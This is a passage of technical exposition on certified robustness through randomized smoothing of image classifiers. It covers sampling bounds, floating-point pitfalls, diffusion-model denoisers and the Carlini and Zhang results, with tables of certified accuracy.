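Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier that has these probabilities at x but favors B at x + δ. It answers A on a half-space on the side opposite δ, which contains a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. It answers B on a half-space in the direction of δ, which contains a share p_B, and gives other classes in the strip between them. At x + δ, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), which is larger because ‖δ‖ > R. Since the real network might be this classifier, no proof that uses only p_A and p_B can guarantee the answer A at x + δ.

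The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with σ = 0.5, attains the bound because its base classifier outputs "+1" on a half-space, z ≥ 0.217. At x = 1 the probability of "+1" is 0.941, so R = 0.5 × 1.566 = 0.783, which is exactly the distance from x to the point where g's output changes. The weak law would certify a radius of only 0.55.

With the small defect in F restored, the region where F answers "+1" is no longer a half-space. The probability at x = 1 drops to 0.926 and R drops to 0.72. The certificate is still correct, but R is now slightly less than the true distance of 0.75, since g changes its answer at about x = 0.25.

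For every two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius R equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. Neural networks aren't linear, so they used an attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 to test how far the true robust radius could exceed R. Among images with a certified radius, the attack found a label change within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%. The true radius is therefore less than 2R for at least half of these images, but the attack doesn't show whether this holds for the rest.

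A larger certificate needs more information about f. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) adds an assumption about how fast the base classifier can change.

### Estimating p_A by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A from votes, and their procedure has become standard:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the guess for A.
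2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from the count, with an error probability α of 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above ½, return A and R = σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh. If the same copies were used both to choose the winner and to measure its share, any votes the winner gained by chance would inflate the estimate. On 2019 graphics cards, the procedure took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

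The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). Given k votes out of n, it is the smallest p for which the probability of k or more votes is at least α. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of 0.57, compared with 0.58 if p_A were known to be 0.99.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that this bound is looser than necessary. Only n + 1 vote counts are possible, so for most values of p the real error rate is below α. Voráček interpolates at random between neighbouring bounds, which brings the error rate to exactly α for every p, and proves that no valid interval does better.

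The procedure replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, which makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when the other votes are scattered across classes. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.36, while the simplified one certifies nothing because p_A is below ½. The full formula requires bounding every class at once, and the error probability α has to cover all of those bounds. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the safe rule allows each bound an error of only α/1000. Delattre and colleagues report that earlier work split α only two ways, and they give a counterexample in which the error rate exceeds the promised level. Their method merges the rarely chosen classes into one, so α has to cover only a few bounds.

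### The number of samples caps the radius

Suppose all n copies vote for A. A class with true probability p would manage this with probability pⁿ, and the Clopper–Pearson bound rules out only those p for which pⁿ is at most α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius the procedure can ever return is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified, R_max, is about 3.2σ for 10,000 samples and 3.8σ for 100,000. This limit applies even to a classifier that always answers A and so has no adversarial examples at any distance. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million.

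Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at R_max, however good the classifier is. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) certified a network from Salman and colleagues on 500 CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 samples each. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 46.8% at a radius of 0.75 and 0% at 1.0, since R_max is 0.95. At σ = 0.12, it was 77.8% at 0.25 and 0% at 0.5. When all 100,000 copies agree, a typical draw of Voráček's randomised interval raises R_max only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

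A larger σ raises the cap on the certified radius proportionally, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. A later section covers substitutes for sampling that need less computation.

### What the certificate assumes about f

The proof holds for any f that is the same function at x and at x + δ. Any fixed processing applied after the noise is added meets this condition.

Khilji and colleagues show why the usual formula fails if a defender discards the cleaned copies on which the classifier is unsure and counts votes only among the rest. If nine copies in ten are discarded and class A gets nine tenths of the remaining votes, A's share is 0.9, but only 0.09 of all noisy copies both are kept and vote for A. The proof limits how fast the 0.09 can change with x, but not how fast A's share of the remaining votes can change, because the fraction of copies kept also changes with x.

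Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample in one dimension with σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, the answer changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away. Dividing by all the copies, including the discarded ones, corrects the error. The shares are then 0.184 and 0.136, and the formula gives (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, the exact distance. Dividing by only the surviving copies remains valid when the region the filter keeps is convex. Khilji and colleagues also tested AuditVotes, a released method that filters votes by confidence, and found label changes inside the radii calculated from the surviving votes alone.

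The votes must also be independent. Voráček and Hein give the example of a base classifier that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 on every later call. A program could certify label 0 with 100,000 votes from those first calls, but the certificate would be worthless after the millionth call.

### Common objections to the certificate

The certificate covers only g, not f or F. Someone who certifies g but deploys a single pass of F to save computing time has no guarantee.

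A certificate doesn't show that the label is right. Certified accuracy can leave out wrong answers only because test images come with correct labels. Deployed systems see unlabeled images, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that no current method comes close to certifying correctness on those.

A certificate can be false because the sampling may overestimate p_A. With α = 0.001, the chance of this is at most 0.1% per image, which allows for up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Making α much smaller lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, because α enters the formula only through α^(1/n). With 100,000 samples, reducing α to 10⁻⁶ lowers that radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to α.

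In practice, users get an estimate of g from a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the image, often 100 or 1,000, which is fewer than certification uses. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the vote fails a significance test, so it returns a label other than g's with probability at most α. An attacker can still make it abstain by moving the image almost to the edge of the ball, where A may have 50.5% of the votes and B 49.5%. Even with 10,000 copies, A then leads by only 100 votes on average, which is one standard deviation, while the test at α = 0.001 requires a lead of about 3.3 standard deviations. The program will usually abstain, even though g is still right.

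Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a margin. By the strong law, the radius has to shrink by σΦ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.126σ, or 0.03 at σ = 0.25, for A to keep at least 55% of the votes. With 10,000 noisy copies, a 55% share is ten standard deviations above half, so abstention inside this smaller ball is practically impossible.

### Computers only approximate Gaussian noise

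Rounding can make a certificate false even when the sampling goes well. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits this. It takes a number *z*, subtracts *a* = 210/255, adds *a* back and returns 1 if the result equals *z*. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. On a computer, subtracting *a* and adding it back can change the last digits of *z*, but it almost never does when *z* was produced by adding noise to *a*.

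With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the base classifier returns 1 for every noisy copy of the point a, and the standard procedure with the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around a. The point 0 is 0.82 away from a, but the base classifier returns 1 for only 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there. The certificate is therefore false, and more samples would not correct it.

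Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. It has 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. They describe how a company could hide such a classifier behind an ordinary network to pass a safety inspection on a test set it already knows.

Rounding breaks the density ratio in the Neyman–Pearson argument. With exact numbers, noise around x and noise around x + δ can produce the same noisy images, only with different probabilities. With rounded numbers, some values that can be reached from x cannot be reached from x + δ. The chance of this is small for a single colour value, perhaps 1%, but it compounds over the 1,536 values that make up half of a CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein estimate that for some pairs of images that differ by at most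 2/255 in each value, a noisy copy of one has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ of also being a possible noisy copy of the other.

Rounding inside the denoiser or the classifier does no harm, because f is then simply whatever function the computer evaluates. Only the noisy image that goes into f has to follow the right distribution. Voráček and Hein's remedy therefore changes only the noise:

- They round each noisy value to a whole number on the 255-step pixel scale before the network sees it. This rounding is the same for every image, so it counts as part of f and the theorem still applies.
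- They draw the rounded values directly from their exact probabilities, using random 64-bit integers. No Gaussian number and no floating-point addition is involved, and the only assumption left is a source of fair coin flips.

In the counterexample, the corrected procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is sound because the other point is 0.82 away. For the ordinary network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius, or two images out of 500. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the program reuses the same noise for all images, and 31.70 seconds if it generates new noise for each one. Reusing noise preserves each certificate's probabilistic guarantee, but when one image gets a wrong certificate, others become more likely to get one too.

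The theorem also assumes fair coin flips. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) presents an attack on smoothing that tampers with the random number generator. Changing one bit in every 64, in the generator's code, was enough for the attack to work. The theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it requires access to the defender's machine and not just to the image.

Rounding can also inflate the radius at the last step, when the program computes it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* demonstrates this on random linear classifiers, where more than half of the attacks changed the label at a distance that ordinary software computes as within the certified radius. Subtracting a fixed safety margin, even one of 0.1, doesn't always help, because the error grows with the number of features and operations. The reliable solution is interval arithmetic, in which the program carries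 a lower and an upper limit through every operation and reports the lower limit as the radius.

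## A diffusion model as the denoiser: Carlini et al.

The certified radius holds for any base classifier f that stays the same when the input moves, so a defender can build f from any parts. In June 2022, Carlini and colleagues built it from two networks that anyone could download, a diffusion model that removes the noise in one call and an ordinary image classifier that labels the result. The existing certificate applies unchanged to this combination. They proved no theorem, trained nothing for their main result, and wrote that the method needs "no new technical ideas". Their paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2023, reports a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method.

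Salman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not train denoisers good enough to match classifiers trained on noise, and left this as an open problem. Diffusion models solved it on ImageNet at small radii, although they were not designed for it.

The program applies the same steps to every noisy image, as the certificate requires. The diffusion network's timestep depends on the noise level σ, not on the clean input x. If it depended on x, f would change with x and the proof would no longer apply.

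### Matching the noise level to a timestep

Smoothing produces the noisy image x + σε, while a diffusion model expects √ᾱ·x + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, in which the picture itself has shrunk. Multiplying the smoothing image by √ᾱ shrinks it in the same way:

√ᾱ·(x + σε) = √ᾱ·x + √ᾱ·σ·ε

The two noise terms agree when √ᾱ·σ = √(1−ᾱ), which gives

σ² = (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ, or equivalently ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²).

The σ in this formula has to be on the diffusion model's pixel scale. Smoothing papers state σ for pixels between 0 and 1, but diffusion models take pixels between −1 and 1. The conversion 2x − 1 doubles the noise, so for σ on the 0-to-1 scale the formula becomes ᾱ = 1/(1 + 4σ²). The last column of the table gives the matching step in the common 1,000-step schedule.

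| σ for pixels in [0,1] | Noise for pixels in [−1,1] | ᾱ | Timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 259 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 397 |

The radius must then be converted back. On the diffusion model's scale the theorem gives 2σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and halving this gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for pixels between 0 and 1. A program that added noise of 0.25 on the wider scale and skipped the halving would report radii twice as large as the proof allows. The published figures are consistent with σ being measured on the 0-to-1 scale. With 10,000 samples no radius can exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at σ = 0.25, and Carlini and colleagues report 71.1% certified accuracy at 0.5 and zero at 1.0 for that noise level. If their σ had been on the wider scale, the proof would have allowed no radius above 0.4.

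Timesteps are whole numbers, so the required ᾱ usually falls between the values at two neighboring timesteps, and the program uses the nearer one. The network therefore receives a slightly wrong noise level, which may make its estimate a little worse. The certificate stays valid as long as the program adds noise with standard deviation exactly σ to the image.

Because a diffusion model learns to denoise at every step of its schedule, a defender can choose any σ without training anything.

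### The algorithm

The whole method takes fewer than 15 lines of code on top of the two networks:

1. Find the timestep t* whose ᾱ matches σ.
2. Rescale the image to [−1,1], add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2σ and multiply by √ᾱ.
3. Call the diffusion network once, with the noisy image and t*, and compute the one-step estimate of the clean image.
4. Give the estimate to the classifier and record its label.
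5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise and count the labels.

For example, a colour value of 0.7 becomes 0.4 on the wider scale. If σ = 0.25 and the random draw is ε = 1.2, the noise is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the noisy value is 1.0, which becomes 0.894 after multiplication by √0.8. If the network predicts ε as 1.1, the one-step estimate is (0.894 − 0.447 × 1.1)/0.894 = 0.45, which is 0.725 on the original scale. The error of 0.1 in the predicted noise therefore causes an error of σ × 0.1 = 0.025 in the pixel.

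Prediction and certification then follow the procedures of Cohen and colleagues without any change.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters that receives no information about what the picture shows. The classifier was BEiT large, which has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean test images correctly. They ran the certification on 1,000 random test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the best earlier result at each radius, taken from several methods.

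| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 | – |
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.3 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 38.1 | 35.5 | 39.8 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 13.1 | 23.4 |

No single classifier has the highest certified accuracy at every radius. The one that reaches 71.1% at radius 0.5 uses σ = 0.25 and cannot certify any input at radius 1.0.

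Carlini and colleagues wrote that they beat every earlier method up to radius 2.0. Their table shows slightly better results at 1.5 and 2.0 for DRT, which trains several networks to vote together. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences at these two radii are too small to separate the methods. At 3.0 the diffusion method is clearly behind, by 7 points according to the text and 10 according to the table.

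Some of that gap at 3.0 may come from sampling. To certify a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0, the lower bound on p_A has to reach 0.9987. With 10,000 copies, the procedure allows only three wrong votes. With 100,000, it allows about 100, a share more than three times as large. The earlier methods used 100,000, according to Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Carlini and colleagues instead blame the denoiser, which they suggest fills in content from the wrong class at high noise.

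### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Carlini et al. used a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and two classifiers. One was a vision transformer (ViT) trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and then on CIFAR-10. It labels 97.9% of clean images correctly. The other was a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, with 95.2% accuracy. They certified all 10,000 test images using 100,000 noisy copies of each. At 825 copies per second on one graphics card, this takes about two minutes per image and 14 days for the whole test set at one noise level.

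They also fine-tuned both classifiers, which means continuing their training briefly, here on CIFAR-10 training images that had gone through noise and denoising.

| Method | Extra images | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Best earlier method | no | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
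| ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Best earlier method | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

The diffusion method is ahead up to radius 0.5, although it needs fine-tuning for a clear lead at 0.5. From radius 0.75 on, classifiers trained on noisy images from the start are still better.

Fine-tuning helped most at the highest noise level. For the Wide-ResNet, accuracy at r = 0 rose from 83.8% to 85.9% at σ = 0.25, from 65.8% to 74.5% at σ = 0.5, and from 33.2% to 55.1% at σ = 1.0. Still, σ = 1.0 did not give the best result at any radius in the table. The off-the-shelf ViT labelled only 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at that noise level, compared with 60.0% for BEiT on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes. A larger image shows the same object with many more pixels, so more information about the object remains at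 the same noise level per pixel.

### How much the denoiser contributed

Carlini and colleagues changed the denoiser and the classifier at the same time, so their headline figures combine the effects of both changes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) puts the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model in front of a ResNet-110, the older kind of classifier that Salman and colleagues and Lee had used. At radius 0.5, this combination certified 45.2% of 500 test images. The custom denoisers had reached 41% and Lee's score network 42%. Replacing the ResNet-110 with the Wide-ResNet raises the figure to 55.7%, and replacing it with the ViT raises it to 63.0%. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over earlier denoised smoothing came from better classifiers, and the better denoiser added only a few points.

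The diffusion model still beat a denoiser of the older design with everything else equal. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their training noise levels, and measured how often an off-the-shelf ViT correctly labelled a single denoised copy.

| Noise levels in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
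| 0.25 only | 79.0 | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 only | 14.5 | 60.1 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 only | 13.9 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Everything from 0 to 0.25 | 84.5 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full range, the standard training | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A model trained at a single noise level, as each of the custom denoisers was, is close to useless at any other, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. More surprisingly, it is also worse at its own level than a model trained at many. At σ = 0.5, the model trained only at that level reaches 60.1%, and the standard model reaches 72.3%. Carlini and colleagues report this effect without explaining it. The benefit has a limit, since including noise far above 1.0 in training slightly lowers accuracy at σ = 1.0, from 46.0% to 44.8%.

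### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model generates a picture in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the program mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise. Denoising an image with σ = 1.0 this way takes 397 network calls, compared with one for the one-step estimate.

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers do better on the one-step estimate than on the iterated result. They argue that the fresh noise added during iteration can only destroy information about the original. With heavy noise, the iterated result is sharper than the one-step estimate but may show something other than the original, and they call the invented detail hallucination. They support this comparison with example pictures and the classifier's labels, but give no accuracy figures for the iterated random process.

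If fresh noise is the problem, a sampler without it should do better, and it did. The EDM sampler, from Karras and colleagues (2022), follows a fixed path from the noisy image to a clean one and adds no random numbers. On CIFAR-10 it takes 18 steps and 35 network calls. Carlini and colleagues measured accuracy on single denoised copies:

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
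| Wide-ResNet | one step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | one step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

Both methods compute their output from the same noisy image, so a difference in available information about the original cannot explain this result. The methods differ in the kind of image they give the classifier. The one-step estimate approximates the posterior mean, which often doesn't look like a real image. *Consistency Purification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data that take only the values +1 and −1, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

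In that example σ is 0.5, and the classifier F answers "+1" only between 0.7 and 1.3. For a noisy reading of 0.1, the one-step estimate is tanh(0.4) = 0.38, which F labels "−1". The deterministic path from 0.1 cannot cross zero, so it ends at +1, which F labels "+1". The reading at which the label changes therefore moves from 0.217 to 0. At x = 1 the probability of the right label rises from 0.941 to 0.977, and the certified radius from 0.78 to 1.0. At x = −1 the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.977, and the radius from 1.22 to 1.0. The one-step estimate favoured "−1" because F gives that label to blurry inputs.

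The deterministic path also has a disadvantage, because it can end at a clean example of the wrong class. If x is 1 and the reading is −0.1, the path ends at exactly −1, whereas the one-step estimate of −0.38 would at least look uncertain.

Certified accuracy improves less than one would expect from the single-copy figures. Li and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ViT, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. At radius 0.5, the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used reached 55.6% with one step. The newer EDM network reached 58.8% with one step and 60.4% with the full deterministic path. Replacing the network gained 3.2 points. The full path gained another 1.6 but took 35 times as many network calls, if the sampler settings were the same.

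Li and colleagues then avoided the extra calls with a consistency model, a network that learns to jump from any point on the deterministic path to its end. It reached 59.8% with a single call. The model produces sharp images, but nothing forces it to reproduce the original image. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to reduce the perceptual difference between its output and the original, which raised the figure to 62.4%. Fine-tuning the ViT as well raised it to 64.8%.

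Random iteration can also help if the program takes the majority label from several runs. The DensePure method does this for each noisy copy, but it is slow. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with DensePure on a single graphics card.

### When the denoised image is no longer the same picture

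Even one-step denoising can damage an image when the noise is strong. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put the ImageNet diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and tested it on clean photographs. They used a single noisy pass with no vote, so their results carry no certificate. At timestep 396, which corresponds to σ = 1.0, classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6% with the smallest version of DINOv2, and depth-estimation error rose by 57% with the largest. In one example the denoiser removed a boat, and the map that should have outlined it was empty.

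Very light noise, at a σ of about 0.02, did almost no harm but gave little protection. An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 3/255 cut classification accuracy to 2.2%.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* attributes the damage to errors in the network's noise estimate. For pixels between 0 and 1, the classifier receives the clean image plus σ times the error in that estimate. The paper calls the resulting change in the classifier's inputs covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average distance between the denoised image and the original grew steadily with σ, though the denoised images were still much closer to the originals than the noisy images were.

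Better training of the diffusion model can shrink this error but cannot remove it, because even an ideal denoiser returns only the posterior mean. The proposed repair leaves the denoiser alone and retrains the classifier on the most harmful errors. For each training image it works as follows:

1. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise ε, add it, denoise and classify.
2. Compute how the classifier's error depends on each value of ε, working backwards through the classifier and the denoiser.
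3. Shift every value of ε by a small step in the direction that increases the error. The step is 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and 0.05 on ImageNet.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise and train the classifier on the result.

The altered noise is no longer Gaussian, but this doesn't affect the certificate, because certification draws fresh Gaussian noise after training. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, of an off-the-shelf classifier, the plain fine-tuning of Carlini and colleagues, and the new method. All three use a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a BEiT-v2 with 87 million parameters on ImageNet.

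| Training of the classifier | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.5 | ImageNet, r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 40 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 49 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 56 | 29 |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images, so the gain of 5.8 points at radius 0.5 amounts to 29 images. The ImageNet figures come from 100 images, so a difference of six points is six images. The gain appears at every ImageNet radius, but its size is uncertain. The baselines also differ from the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported, because the classifier is smaller, the test images are different and σ = 0.25 is missing.

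The study also reports average certified radii, but some are impossible under its own formula, which counts misclassified images as zero. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, no radius can exceed 1.6 with 10,000 samples, so a classifier with 73% accuracy can average at most 1.17, but the study lists 1.250. It probably averaged over correctly classified images only, which makes the figures unsuitable for comparison with those in other papers.

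Jang and colleagues do the opposite with the worst denoised images and leave them out of training. They argue that a classifier learns something false when it has to call an image "cat" after the denoiser has turned the cat into something else. They count a denoised image as hallucinated if the classifier doesn't give it the original label, and update this judgement throughout training. The test is crude, since a classifier can also mislabel an image whose content is intact. During training, they also search for adversarial examples near the denoised images, but only when all the denoised copies of an original keep its label.

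Without that restriction, training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 failed, reaching only 11.2% accuracy, barely above guessing. With it, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 23.7%, compared with 17.3% for plain fine-tuning, but accuracy at r = 0 fell from 54.4% to 48.1%. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues kept the denoiser of Carlini and colleagues but used a classifier less than a third as large and adjusted only 1% of its parameters. They certified 71.9% at radius 0.5, about the same as the 71.1% from 2022, and 39.4% at radius 2.0, up from 29.5%. Their gains at large radii support the view that invented content limited the 2022 results there more than any weakness in the theorem did.

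### Later results

Later work has improved on the 2022 figures. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reached 53.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, compared with 38.1% for Carlini and colleagues. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) kept the one-step diffusion denoiser but let the noise level vary from image to image, and reported further gains on ImageNet.

Lei and colleagues removed the separate denoiser. They trained one network to produce similar internal representations for neighbouring points on the same deterministic path, so that a noisy image and its clean original also have similar representations, and then fine-tuned it with class labels. Each noisy copy needs only one call of this network. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is higher than that of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at large radii, with about 85 times less computation. Unlike the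 2022 method, it requires training a new network.

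## How far a denoised input lands from the original: Zhang et al.

Carlini and colleagues certified their classifier without a theory of what the diffusion model does to an image. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried to supply one with two theorems about where a denoised input lands. These theorems motivated their method, DiffSmooth, which adds a little noise back to each denoised image before classifying it. DiffSmooth certifies larger radii, but it computes them with the radius theorem of Cohen and colleagues and doesn't use the two new theorems.

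### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns the full reverse process, the random many-step denoising with which a diffusion model generates pictures. In continuous time, an image x at time t changes by

dx = −½γ(t)[x + 2∇log p_t(x)] dt + √γ(t) dw,

with t running backwards from t* to 0. Here γ(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, p_t is the density of noisy images at time t, and dw is fresh random noise. Each small backward step stretches the image slightly, which undoes the shrinking of the forward process. It also pushes the image along the score ∇log p_t and adds noise.

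Let z be the input to the denoiser, x the original image, and s = 2σ the noise level on the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1. The process starts from √ᾱ·z at the timestep that matches s. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The density of clean images is smooth (twice continuously differentiable), and their average squared length is finite.
- The score is never longer than C/2, at any point and any time, for some constant C.

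Then the result x̂ of the reverse process satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x‖ + s·C_η + τC,

where τ = ½ ln(1 + s²) and C_η = √(d + 2√(d ln(1/η)) + 2 ln(1/η)). For the d = 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, C_η is only slightly larger than √d. At η = 0.001 it is 58.1, compared with 55.4. The probability refers to the random numbers of the reverse process while z stays fixed, so an attacker cannot choose a z for which the bound fails more often.

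The proof has three steps:

1. Leave out the score. The remaining equation only stretches the image and adds noise, and it has an exact solution. The stretching cancels the factor √ᾱ, and the accumulated noise has variance s² in every value, so the result is z + sε′ with ε′ standard Gaussian.
2. Put the score back. Its pushes have length at most C/2 and act at the rate γ(t), so together they move the image by at most the integral of γ(t)·C/2, which is τC.
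3. Limit the length of ε′. Its square follows a chi-squared distribution, and a standard inequality gives ‖ε′‖ ≤ C_η with probability at least 1 − η. The triangle inequality then adds up the three lengths.

Step 2 has a small mistake. The process stretches every push along with the image for the rest of the run, and the printed proof leaves this out. Correcting it changes the last term from τC to (e^τ − 1)C but keeps the form of the bound. The two terms hardly differ at σ = 0.25, where the corrected one is 0.118C instead of 0.112C, but at σ = 1.0 it is 1.24C instead of 0.80C.

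The proof adapts the one for DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). DiffPure adds noise to the input before it starts the reverse process, so its proof has two independent noise terms, whose variances add up to 2s². Nie and colleagues' constant is therefore √2 times C_η. Zhang and colleagues describe C_η as half as large, but it is about 71% as large.

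For a smoothed classifier, the older theorem is tighter. Smoothing first adds noise to the input, and Theorem 1 counts this noise towards ‖z − x‖. The triangle inequality then adds its length to that of the reverse noise, as if both pointed the same way. But two independent noise vectors of equal length in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their sum is only about √2 times as long as each.

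### The bound for a CIFAR-10 image

The table gives the noise terms on the scale from −1 to 1, with √d in place of C_η and without the score term. On this scale, every CIFAR-10 image lies in a cube whose diagonal is 2√3072 ≈ 111. The last column gives the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples, on the same scale.

| σ | Length of the smoothing noise | Noise terms, Zhang and colleagues | Noise terms, Nie and colleagues | Largest certifiable radius |
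|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 39.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 55.4 | 110.9 | 78.4 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 110.9 | 221.7 | 156.8 | 7.6 |

At σ = 0.25, the bound allows the denoised image to lie 55.4 from the original, even if the score term is zero. A uniform mid-grey image sits at the centre of the cube, so it is never further than 55.4 from any image in the cube. The theorem is therefore consistent with a denoiser that turns every photograph plain grey. At σ = 0.5, the noise terms equal the diagonal of the cube, so the bound rules out no image.

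A certified radius of 0.5 is 1.0 on this scale. An attack of that length raises the bound by less than 2%, from 55.4 to at most 56.4. A ball of that radius around the original contains pictures of every class, so Theorem 1 limits how far the denoised input lands from the original but cannot rule out adversarial examples. Ruling them out would require a classifier that gives the right label everywhere in a ball of radius 55, and no classifier can do this for two pictures of different classes whose balls overlap.

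The right-hand side is also never smaller than ‖z − x‖, so the theorem cannot show that denoising brings the input closer to the original. Nie and colleagues note that the bound in their version is smallest at t* = 0, which means no purification. The triangle inequality treats the score as one more disturbance, although the score moves a noisy image back towards the data.

### Testing the premise on a Gaussian

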